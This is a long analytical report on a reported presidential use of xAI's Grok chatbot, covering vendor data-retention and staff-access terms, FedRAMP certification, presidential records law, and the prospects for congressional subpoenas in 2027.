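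Encryption protects a prompt while it crosses the network or sits on a disk, so someone who intercepts the traffic or steals the disk gets scrambled data. But the vendor normally holds the keys, because its model has to process the unencrypted text. Encryption therefore does little against a curious employee with the right permissions, a hacker who has taken over that employee's account, or a court that orders the vendor to hand over the chat. Some companies run models in sealed hardware designed to keep out even their own administrators, but the customer has to trust that the design works.

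### A consumer app on a personal phone

xAI's terms for ordinary users changed on October 27, 2026, the day before Raskin and Garcia's letter. By then the company's documents called it SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) gives the company a permanent licence to store, use and distribute what users type "for any purpose". Authorised employees may review conversations to improve the product, investigate security incidents or misuse, and meet legal obligations. Users can choose whether the company trains its models on their chats, unless they use Grok without logging in, where the company allows that.

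These terms came ten months after the reported Oval Office session. The list from May 2025 is closer in time and describes similar practices. In it, xAI said a "limited number" of authorised staff might read conversations, but did not give the number. Users could turn off training or use a "Private Chat", which did not appear in their history and which xAI would delete within 30 days. The company could keep material longer for safety, security or legal reasons. It also asked users not to put personal or sensitive information in their questions, which would seem to include a president's thoughts about capturing a foreign leader.

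If Musk had signed in to his own account, his settings would have determined whether xAI could train on Trump's question, and he could have reread the whole exchange later without any special access as the company's owner. The October 2026 terms forbid users to make their accounts available to anyone else, but xAI would probably not enforce that against Musk.

Different terms apply to Grok inside X. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms count prompts and outputs as user content, which X's licence lets it publish and use to train AI. This legal permission does not show that X publishes private chats.

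xAI seems to have expected some government bodies to use the consumer service. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes in its *Provision record* a clause for federal, state and local bodies that use the service "in your official capacity" and cannot legally accept its rules on governing law and courts. The clause helps a government lawyer with where a dispute is heard, but it does not promise that xAI's employees will not read the government's conversations.

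### A business account

A business account offers considerably more protection on paper. In the business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), also updated on October 27, the company says it will not train models on customers' prompts or outputs, "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". Someone at the White House would therefore have to check the settings. Under another exception, described in SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, the company may offer free credits to customers who agree to let it train on their data.

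xAI's business terms require the company to delete conversations within 30 days of the end of a session. It can keep them longer if the contract or the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them for safety, security or an investigation of suspected abuse. It also reserves the right to monitor use for violations. So a business contract restricts what xAI's staff may do with a prompt about Maduro, but some of them could still read it.

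Customers who connect their own software to Grok can choose "zero data retention". The company then promises to delete each exchange as soon as it delivers the output, and always within an hour of finishing the request. It warns customers that it cannot recover anything afterwards, even for a subpoena.

Zero retention would be very good for secrecy but would complicate record-keeping. If the White House didn't save its own copies, xAI would delete the only record. The ordinary 30-day limit would create the same problem. But because zero retention works through the customer's own software, the White House could have that software save every prompt and output before xAI deleted them.

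Vendors can also change their retention policies. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping users' data for 30 days for safety work, even though it had zero-retention agreements with several business customers, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Anthropic's purpose was reasonable, since a company can't investigate a dangerous use of its model if it has deleted the data. A government customer would still want a contract that requires its consent to such a change.

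### A system hosted for government

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is the best public example of a chatbot service hosted for government. Fortune (2026) reported that its version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on that data. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT and Grok at the same security level, according to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026). The two vendors may still have accepted different terms on training or staff access, which Congress would have to check in the contracts.

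Jamison also writes that Grok on GenAI.mil has "persistent projects" and reusable playbooks, which the department says can help it preserve institutional knowledge. Because these features keep earlier work, they also leave more for an intruder or a prying administrator to find.

Outsiders can still have access to systems hosted for government, because somebody has to maintain them. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped the practice. Congress would therefore need to ask about subcontractors as well as the chatbot vendor.

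The table below compares the routes for the question about Maduro. The consumer and business columns follow xAI's October 2026 terms. The last column uses GenAI.mil as a guide, but a White House system could have different terms.

| | Consumer app on a personal phone | Business account | System hosted for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | xAI's systems, in the history of whoever signed in | xAI's systems, briefly or for up to 30 days in most cases | An environment the government has approved |
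| Vendor staff access | Authorised staff, for product work, security and legal reasons | Mainly to run the service and check for abuse | Depends on the contract and who maintains the system |
| Training use | Depends on the user's setting; no choice without logging in | No, unless settings or a separate deal allow it | No for ChatGPT; Grok's contract terms would need checking |
| Deletion | Up to 30 days after the user deletes, with legal exceptions | Within 30 days of the session, with exceptions; within an hour under zero retention | Depends on the system's settings and the government's record-keeping rules |
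| Court orders | Can reach what xAI still holds | Can reach what xAI still holds, normally nothing under zero retention | Would probably go to the government, which could claim privilege |

### Chats that reached other people

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Users had pressed a "share" button that created a web page for each conversation, and search engines had found the pages. Some of the conversations included uploaded documents and personal details. xAI had warned in its list from May that search engines might index links that users posted publicly, but many people who press "share" only mean to send a chat to a friend. OpenAI had withdrawn a similar feature from ChatGPT about three weeks before the Forbes report.

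An aide could make the same mistake by sharing Trump's chat with a colleague through a public link. Turning off these links in a business or government system can reduce the risk.

Another weakness is that a court can order a chatbot company to keep chats that users have deleted. In 2025, the New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on May 13 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements. Its duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, but it still had to keep many of those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her decision in January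 2026.

The users were not parties to that case. If Trump had put his question to ChatGPT on a personal account in the summer of 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep the output because of a dispute over newspaper articles. Even with his name removed from the chat, he might have been identifiable if he had written "my administration" in the prompt.

xAI had its own incident in July 2026, involving Grok Build, a tool for programmers. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, Axios reported. That is about 26,000 times as much as necessary. The user of such a tool may know exactly what he typed and have no idea what else left his computer. An ordinary chat about Maduro would not upload a hard drive, but the case is a warning about giving AI tools access to White House files.

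Musk responded to complaints about a coding tool by promising that the company would "completely and utterly" delete all the user data it had received up to then. He probably meant the files that the tool's users had uploaded. Taken literally, though, the promise would also cover old Grok chats, and xAI might have erased its log of the December session three months before Raskin and Garcia asked the White House to preserve one.

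### What an unclassified question gives away

Any of these vendors could learn something important from a president without seeing a classified document. The reported question about Maduro, for example, reveals a possible operation to any reader who knows that Trump is asking.

An account's email address, the phone's location or other chats in the same history could identify Trump even if the prompt doesn't include his name. xAI's October 2026 consumer terms also let the company collect technical information about users' devices and use of the service, and treat this "usage data" as its own property.

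A series of questions reveals more than any one of them. Suppose Trump had followed his question about public opinion with others about the weather in Caracas in early January, the range of a particular helicopter, and how quickly a federal court in Manhattan must hear a new defendant. TIME did not report that he asked any of these. Each would have been harmless by itself and quoted no secret, but together they would have outlined the target, the season, the method and what was to happen to Maduro afterwards. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information addressed this problem by allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination revealed something new.

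A filter that blocks documents marked "secret" would miss questions like these. White House staff would need a rule about subjects, such as "do not discuss possible military operations in a commercial chatbot", and some judgement to apply it.

But the danger is easy to exaggerate. A vendor with millions of users would not notice one question about Venezuela unless someone looked for it or a filter flagged it. A president also reveals his interests in other ways, including to guests in the Oval Office.

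### FedRAMP and xAI's application

FedRAMP, which covers only unclassified work, used to sort cloud services by how much harm a breach would do. "Low" meant limited harm, "Moderate" meant serious harm, and "High" meant severe or catastrophic harm, such as loss of life. Rules that took effect in July 2026 replaced these levels with classes. Class B corresponds to Low, C to Moderate and D to High, while A is a new entry class for companies that plan to seek a higher one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

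The programme also stopped calling its approval an "authorisation", because too many people thought this meant that the whole government had accepted a product's risks. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that approval does not mean this, so each agency still has to decide whether the product is safe enough for its own use. An agency might accept a chatbot for drafting press releases and reject it for personnel files.

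The Agriculture Department's sponsorship of xAI for a FedRAMP High authorisation became public in April 2026. To get the authorisation, the company has to meet more than 400 security requirements and go through an outside assessment and a review of its documents, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. The accounting firm Schellman estimated that the process could take a couple of years. In May, the FedRAMP marketplace showed no authorisations for Grok for Government and one each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Wilkinson reported that xAI was still pursuing its authorisation at the end of October.

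xAI may also have a deadline problem. The May listing put Grok on the programme's older track, known as Rev5, which will stop accepting new certifications on June 11, 2027. That is only about 14 months after the sponsorship became public. If Schellman's estimate is right, xAI could miss the date and have to move to the new, faster track, called 20x.

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that no company had reached Class D on the new FedRAMP track by early November 2026. Perplexity had just become the first company to get a full Class C certification there, which let GSA and the Agriculture Department use its product. ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot stage, Gemini for Government had a Class B certification, and Anthropic had started the process. OpenAI acknowledges that its FedRAMP version lacks some features of the commercial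 one, which gives officials a reason to use the commercial app on their phones instead.

These results cover each vendor's own product. Agencies can also use some companies' models through cloud services, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, that have separate approvals. This can change who sees a prompt, because the cloud company may run the model on its own servers without sending the conversation to the model's maker.

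According to GSA's announcement, the 42-cent Grok deal let agencies upgrade to a version "aligned" with FedRAMP. Aligned does not mean certified, because a company can design a product to meet FedRAMP's requirements before anyone has checked that it does.

Even a High authorisation would not address much of the lawmakers' concern. FedRAMP examines security controls, including how a company limits and records its employees' access to customer data. It does not assess whether Grok's account of Venezuelan opinion is accurate or slanted. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that approving Grok would damage public trust in how the government adopts AI, because of its biased outputs. That may be a good reason not to buy Grok, but it is outside the scope of a FedRAMP assessment.

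### Which rules bind the White House

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on AI, one about using it and one about buying it. The memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires agencies' contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public government data, including prompts and outputs, to train commercial AI unless the agency explicitly agrees. With such a clause in the contract, the White House would not have to rely on an aide to choose the right setting.

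The memorandum applies to new solicitations from about the beginning of October 2025. GSA announced its deal with xAI earlier, on September 25, so the memorandum alone doesn't show that the deal includes the same protection, though agencies may well have secured it.

It is unclear how far these rules apply within the White House. M-25-22 takes its definition of an agency from Title 44 of the U.S. Code, which expressly includes the Executive Office of the President. The Freedom of Information Act has similar wording, but in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) the Supreme Court read it to exclude the President's immediate personal staff and units whose only job is to advise him. A White House lawyer could argue for the same reading here. OMB would be covered under either reading, but the chief of staff's office might not be.

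Trump is even less constrained. OMB works for him, and he could change or waive its memoranda, which also give outsiders no right to sue. A separate memorandum that Obama signed in 2015 created a director of White House information technology but left the President in control of the systems that serve him. In practice, an adviser willing to argue with a president may be the most effective restraint on how he uses his phone.

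FedRAMP cannot restrict a president's choice of app either. An uncertified product may be secure, but the office using it has less independent evidence of that.

The Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from across the government, sets security standards for "national security systems", a legal category that includes networks for classified information, intelligence work and the command of military forces. FedRAMP and OMB's buying memorandum do not cover these systems. The Pentagon uses Impact Level 6 for cloud services that handle information classified up to Secret, so the Level 5 approval it announced for Grok in August does not permit anyone to enter classified information on GenAI.mil.

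Classified networks are separate from the public internet. A vendor offering a chatbot on one has to install the model inside the network or in a classified cloud, so prompts stay there. Vendor employees without clearance can't look them up, although cleared staff may be able to while maintaining the system. If the President wants to ask AI about a planned operation, a classified network is the sensible place to do it. The reported agreement to put Grok on the Pentagon's classified systems came two months after the Oval Office session, so it cannot explain how Trump used Grok in December.

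### Whether xAI can read White House queries

These terms and approvals, like the agency contracts and inventories, don't show which chatbots, if any, the White House has approved for the President or his advisers. White House staff could be using one of these products, a tool that runs through another company's cloud, or a chatbot on their own phones.

The documents also do not establish whether xAI can read White House queries. If Trump used the consumer app, xAI's terms allowed some of its employees to review the exchange, but that permission is not evidence that anyone did. If he used a business account with zero retention, xAI promised not to keep the exchange, but the White House would need a way to verify that.

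The terms do not say whether Musk counts as "authorised personnel". He could ask an employee for a copy of a chat, and the terms do not describe any special protection for a president's account. xAI might have internal controls that would stop him, such as requiring two people to approve access to sensitive accounts.

The most useful evidence would be an access log, which records every time an employee opens a customer's conversation. It could show that nobody had looked at Trump's chat, if it were complete and nobody could edit it. A government contract can give the customer a right to inspect the log. Someone who borrows a friend's phone has no contract with the vendor and would have to ask the friend.

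## The White House reply, the election and the November 11 deadline

The White House's only known reply came on October 29, one day after the letter's date. "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law," an unnamed official told Politico, in a statement Kimmins reprinted. The Korea Times reported that the White House did not immediately respond when AFP asked for comment.

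### What "required" covers

The official did not explain which records are "required". There are at least three views of that:

- Raskin and Garcia think the law requires the White House to keep every official prompt and output of the President, his staff and his advisers.
- Judge Bates ordered White House staff to follow the Presidential Records Act, but his order does not cover Trump.
- The Justice Department thinks the Act is unconstitutional and requires nothing of Trump.

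An official who held any of these views could have given Politico that sentence honestly.

The White House had made a broader promise in April, a week after the Justice Department published its opinion. *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* (Lucas, 2026) quotes a spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, as saying that Trump would "maintain a rigorous records retention program". That promise did not depend on what the law requires, but it was voluntary, so Trump could drop it. Jackson also did not mention chatbots. Later that month, Schiff (2026) and other Democratic senators asked the White House counsel to confirm by May 8 that the White House would keep obeying the Act, which would have been a firmer commitment.

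The official also didn't tell Politico whether a log of the December session exists. The reply didn't address vendors or security, which took up much of the briefing request. These issues are separate from preservation, since the White House could save every prompt and still have no contract with xAI, set no limit on what staff type into Grok, and not know which xAI employees can read it.

The official could have said in one line whether the White House treats the President's prompts as presidential records, but did not. Without that answer, the trade press stayed cautious. Government Executive ran its November 2 story under the headline *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026), while the lawmakers had written that the White House "legally must" keep them.

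Musk and xAI do not appear to have responded in public. Kimmins asked Musk for comment but printed none. Neither Kimmins nor AFP quoted a Republican committee chair, and no statement from one has turned up elsewhere. A chair could easily have commented in an interview that got little attention.

### The election of November 3

Democrats won the House on November 3. They also won the Senate, according to projections in ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026). That night, Garcia advised the administration to "lawyer up."

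Until then, Trump's lawyers could treat the letter as a request from two members with no power to enforce it. TIME had pointed out before the vote that Raskin and Garcia were in line to chair the Judiciary and Oversight committees if their party won. The day after the election, NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) noted that the majority would let Democrats subpoena records and compel testimony. Bullis (2026) reported in *Democrats pledge ‘aggressive’ oversight agenda of Trump* that by November 8 Democrats were saying they would go to court if the White House dodged their subpoenas.

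Democrats will also have a Senate majority that can issue subpoenas. It will include senators such as Elizabeth Warren, who had already asked the Pentagon about Grok's security.

Republicans keep their committee chairmanships until the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Raskin and Garcia still could not compel anyone to brief them when the November 11 deadline arrived.

### The deadline

A White House letter to Garcia dated November 9 was apparently about something else. In it, White House Counsel Will Scharf wrote that the administration was "monitoring" what Democrats in Congress said as they chose their targets. He warned that their efforts "may cross the line into blatant criminality", according to NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026). NPR's account of the letter does not mention chatbots or the briefing.

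There is no public report that the White House held, refused or postponed the briefing. News searches on December 6, 2026 found nothing published after November 2 about the October letter. The searches were limited and none focused on the deadline, so they could have missed a short item.

The silence is hard to interpret because the lawmakers had asked for a private session, and officials could have briefed them without anyone telling the press. Most likely, the White House let the deadline pass. It had no legal duty to reply, and two days before the deadline its counsel was warning Garcia about crimes. The two lawmakers also had good reason to publicise any briefing, even if they kept its contents private. But they had equally good reason to complain about a refusal, so this remains a guess.

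### The investigation plans of November

Garcia set out his plans on November 18 by releasing 12 letters that told people to preserve documents, though NPR counted 13 recipients. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) groups the letters under four subjects, none of them AI chats: the Trump family's business dealings, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security, and the White House's handling of the Epstein files.

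The part of the announcement closest to AI is a letter to Catherine Townsend, who runs the Trust for the National Mall. Garcia asked about $600 million from taxpayers and private donors, and named the chipmaker Nvidia as a top donor that had allegedly received favourable regulatory treatment. His inquiry concerns donations, not what Trump types into a chatbot. *House Dems prepare for broad Trump family probe* (Allen, 2026) does not name Musk among the recipients, but its list is incomplete.

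One of the letters could indirectly cover AI chats. Garcia wrote to Stephen Miller, by then the White House chief of staff, about abuses by immigration officers. Garcia's office said the letters covered "all records, communications, and information" relevant to future investigations. If Miller had asked a chatbot to help plan immigration raids, the letter would seem to cover the log. It would not cover the log of a question about Venezuela unless the question also concerned immigration enforcement.

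Raskin followed with letters dated November 19 to the Justice Department, the FBI, Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Bureau of Prisons. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Puts DOJ, FBI, DHS, ICE, and Bureau of Prisons* (2026) announced them the next day. The letters again concerned disappearing records, this time on messaging apps. In the letter to FBI Director Kash Patel, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Raskin named eleven services, including Signal, WhatsApp, Truth Social and X. He did not name any chatbots, although he had named five in his letter to Trump three weeks earlier.

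The list was not exhaustive, and Raskin also told the FBI to preserve all "electronically stored information", so an FBI employee's chatbot log could fall within the demand. But the letter relies on the Federal Records Act, which covers agencies, so it does not protect a log in the Oval Office.

Raskin had much better evidence for the Signal complaint. He attached a copy of a chat between the FBI's general counsel, Samuel Ramer, and Drew Lynch, an associate of Donald Trump Jr., about a person wanted on health care fraud charges. According to Raskin, the two men had apparently set the messages to delete automatically after a week. He had only press accounts of the Grok session, and those relied on anonymous officials. This may explain why he pursued Signal first, though he hasn't said so.

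Neither man named AI chats as a priority in November, but they could become one. Garcia called his letters "just the beginning", and Democrats had "yet to definitively specify" their targets, according to Klawans (2026) in *Who will Democrats investigate in the new Congress?*

### Whom the committees could subpoena in 2027

Once Raskin and Garcia become chairs, they will probably be able to issue subpoenas without a committee vote, as the chairs of both committees could in recent Congresses. To turn their October request into a subpoena, they would have to write a new demand and choose whom to send it to.

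| Recipient | What it could supply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Logs, chatbot policies, a list of accounts in official use | Executive privilege |
| National Archives | Its own correspondence with the White House about chatbot records | It cannot release a sitting president's records without his direction |
| GSA | The Grok agreement, its data terms and the offices that signed up | Probably few, but a personal account would not appear |
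| xAI | Contracts, staff access rules, access logs and any surviving chats | Trump or Musk could sue; the company may have deleted the chats |

GSA would be the sensible place for a committee to start. Its files could show whether any part of the Executive Office had accepted the Grok offer and whether xAI may train on government prompts, and the committee could get them without seeking the President's papers. The Archives could say whether Trump had ever asked for the Archivist's views before destroying chatbot records.

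xAI has no executive privilege of its own, and it might be able to answer the question that matters most about access, which is whether any employee opened Trump's chat. The content of the chat is another matter. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, limits when online services can disclose what their users write, and it has no explicit exception for Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers conversations with a chatbot. A committee could avoid that fight by asking first for the access log without the conversation.

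### Privilege and the *Mazars* test

If a committee demanded the Grok log from the White House, Trump could claim executive privilege. The usual argument is that the privilege protects candid advice. This is a weak reason to withhold Grok's answers, since a chatbot, unlike a human adviser, has no career that disclosure could damage. The argument applies better to Trump's questions, because a president also needs room to consider bad ideas before rejecting them.

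Musk's presence would weaken the privilege claim because he no longer worked for the government. But the Justice Department argued in 2007 that privilege can cover White House consultations with outsiders, and it would presumably argue the same about Musk.

The nearest precedent favours Trump. In 1973 the Senate's Watergate committee sued for tapes of Nixon's conversations, and the next year the D.C. Circuit ruled that the committee had to show the tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The committee lost, partly because the House Judiciary Committee already had copies. A saved chatbot session from the Oval Office is about the closest modern equivalent to those tapes. A House committee would have one advantage over the senators, since nobody else in Congress is known to have a copy of the log.

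Even if the chats are not privileged, a subpoena for them has to pass a test that the Supreme Court set in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). House committees had subpoenaed Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records, and Trump sued to stop them from complying. The Court rejected both sides' positions. It refused to make Congress meet the strict standard for privileged papers, but it also refused to treat the President like any other witness. It told judges to consider four matters in particular:

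1. Does Congress's legislative purpose justify involving the President's papers, or could it get the information elsewhere?
2. Is the subpoena any broader than it needs to be?
3. How good is Congress's evidence that the subpoena would advance a valid legislative purpose?
4. How heavy a burden would it put on the President?

A demand for every prompt since January 2025 would probably fail on the second point. One limited to a single December session would have a better chance on that point and would be easy to answer if a log survives.

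The first and third points are harder for Raskin and Garcia. To write a law requiring the White House to save chatbot logs, for example, they would need to know which products officials use and whether the logs save automatically. They would not obviously need to know what Trump asked about Maduro. The content of that exchange would be more relevant to a law restricting the use of chatbots in military decisions, but they would have to explain why an account of how officials used the answer would not be enough.

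The *Mazars* subpoenas went to private companies, but the Court still applied its test because they sought the President's information. The same test would therefore apply if the committee demanded Trump's conversations from xAI. A request for the company's contracts or security rules would be much easier to defend because it would have less to do with his papers.

### Congressional access under the records law

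The Presidential Records Act (44 U.S.C. § 2205) lets a congressional committee get presidential records on subjects within its jurisdiction if it needs the information for its business and cannot get it elsewhere. The White House or a former president can still claim privilege.

In practice, the rule helps Congress get former presidents' records, because a committee cannot use it to bypass a sitting president and get records from the Archives. Trump is due to leave office on January 20, 2029, about two weeks after the Congress elected in November 2026 ends. Raskin and Garcia could use the rule for his second-term records only if Democrats keep the House in 2028 and the records have been saved.

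### How long a court fight could take

The *Mazars* case began with subpoenas in April 2019 and ended with a settlement in September 2022, more than a year and a half after Trump left office. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, also in April 2019, and he testified behind closed doors in June 2021. The courts never issued a final ruling on whether the committee could sue to enforce that subpoena.

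House subpoenas also expire at the end of each two-year Congress. A new House can reissue them, but only if its leaders want to. A White House that expects to lose in court can therefore still benefit from prolonging the case until the Congress ends.

The House could instead vote to hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the department has long held that it should not prosecute officials who follow a president's claim of privilege.

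Cases move faster when the sitting president cooperates. In August 2021 the committee investigating the January 6 attack asked the Archives for Trump's first-term records under section 2205. President Biden declined to claim privilege over the first batches, and Trump sued. In January 2022, about five months after the request, the Supreme Court refused to block their release. Raskin and Garcia cannot expect the same cooperation while Trump is president.

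### Oversight or politics

Raskin and Garcia argue that the public has to know who shapes government decisions. They raised the possibility that "an unelected oligarch is influencing U.S. policy through his AI-generated alter ego" in a passage that House Oversight Democrats included in their press release. House rules give the Oversight Committee responsibility for federal purchasing and public records, so questions about chatbot contracts and logs are within its jurisdiction.

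White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis responded to Garcia's November letters by saying that Democrats who pursue "sham investigations" are "choosing to work against the American people". The Justice Department sent leading Democrats letters raising the possibility of criminal prosecution for aggressive oversight of Trump and his aides. Its argument depends on whether an inquiry has a "legitimate legislative purpose", according to News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026). Allen reported that at least one US attorney had already targeted Democrats who promised oversight.

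The threat of prosecution looks weak. NPR reported that legal experts have broadly rejected the idea that overzealous investigations could be a crime, because Congress has the authority to oversee the executive branch. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for their legislative acts, and courts have held that these include issuing committee subpoenas.

The milder criticism is more persuasive. The conservative columnist Byron York expected some of the Democrats' oversight to be legitimate and some to be "pure politics" (York (2026), in *House Democrats signal investigation targets*). York, Bis and the Justice Department were all discussing the wider plans, and none of them appears to have addressed the chatbot letter specifically. But parts of that letter would fit York's description of "pure politics". The lawmakers dated it six days before the election, and Politico had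 it before the public did. The letter also called Grok a "Hitler-friendly chatbot with a predilection for child pornography", which is odd language for a request to the White House for a confidential conversation.

Political motives do not make an inquiry invalid. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court said that bad motives alone would not invalidate an investigation that serves a legislative purpose, but that Congress has no power to expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. The requests about retention, contracts and access clearly serve a legislative purpose. "Americans have a right to know" is a weaker basis for demanding the conversations themselves. Raskin and Garcia would have a much stronger basis if they proposed a bill on White House chatbot records that bound presidents of both parties.
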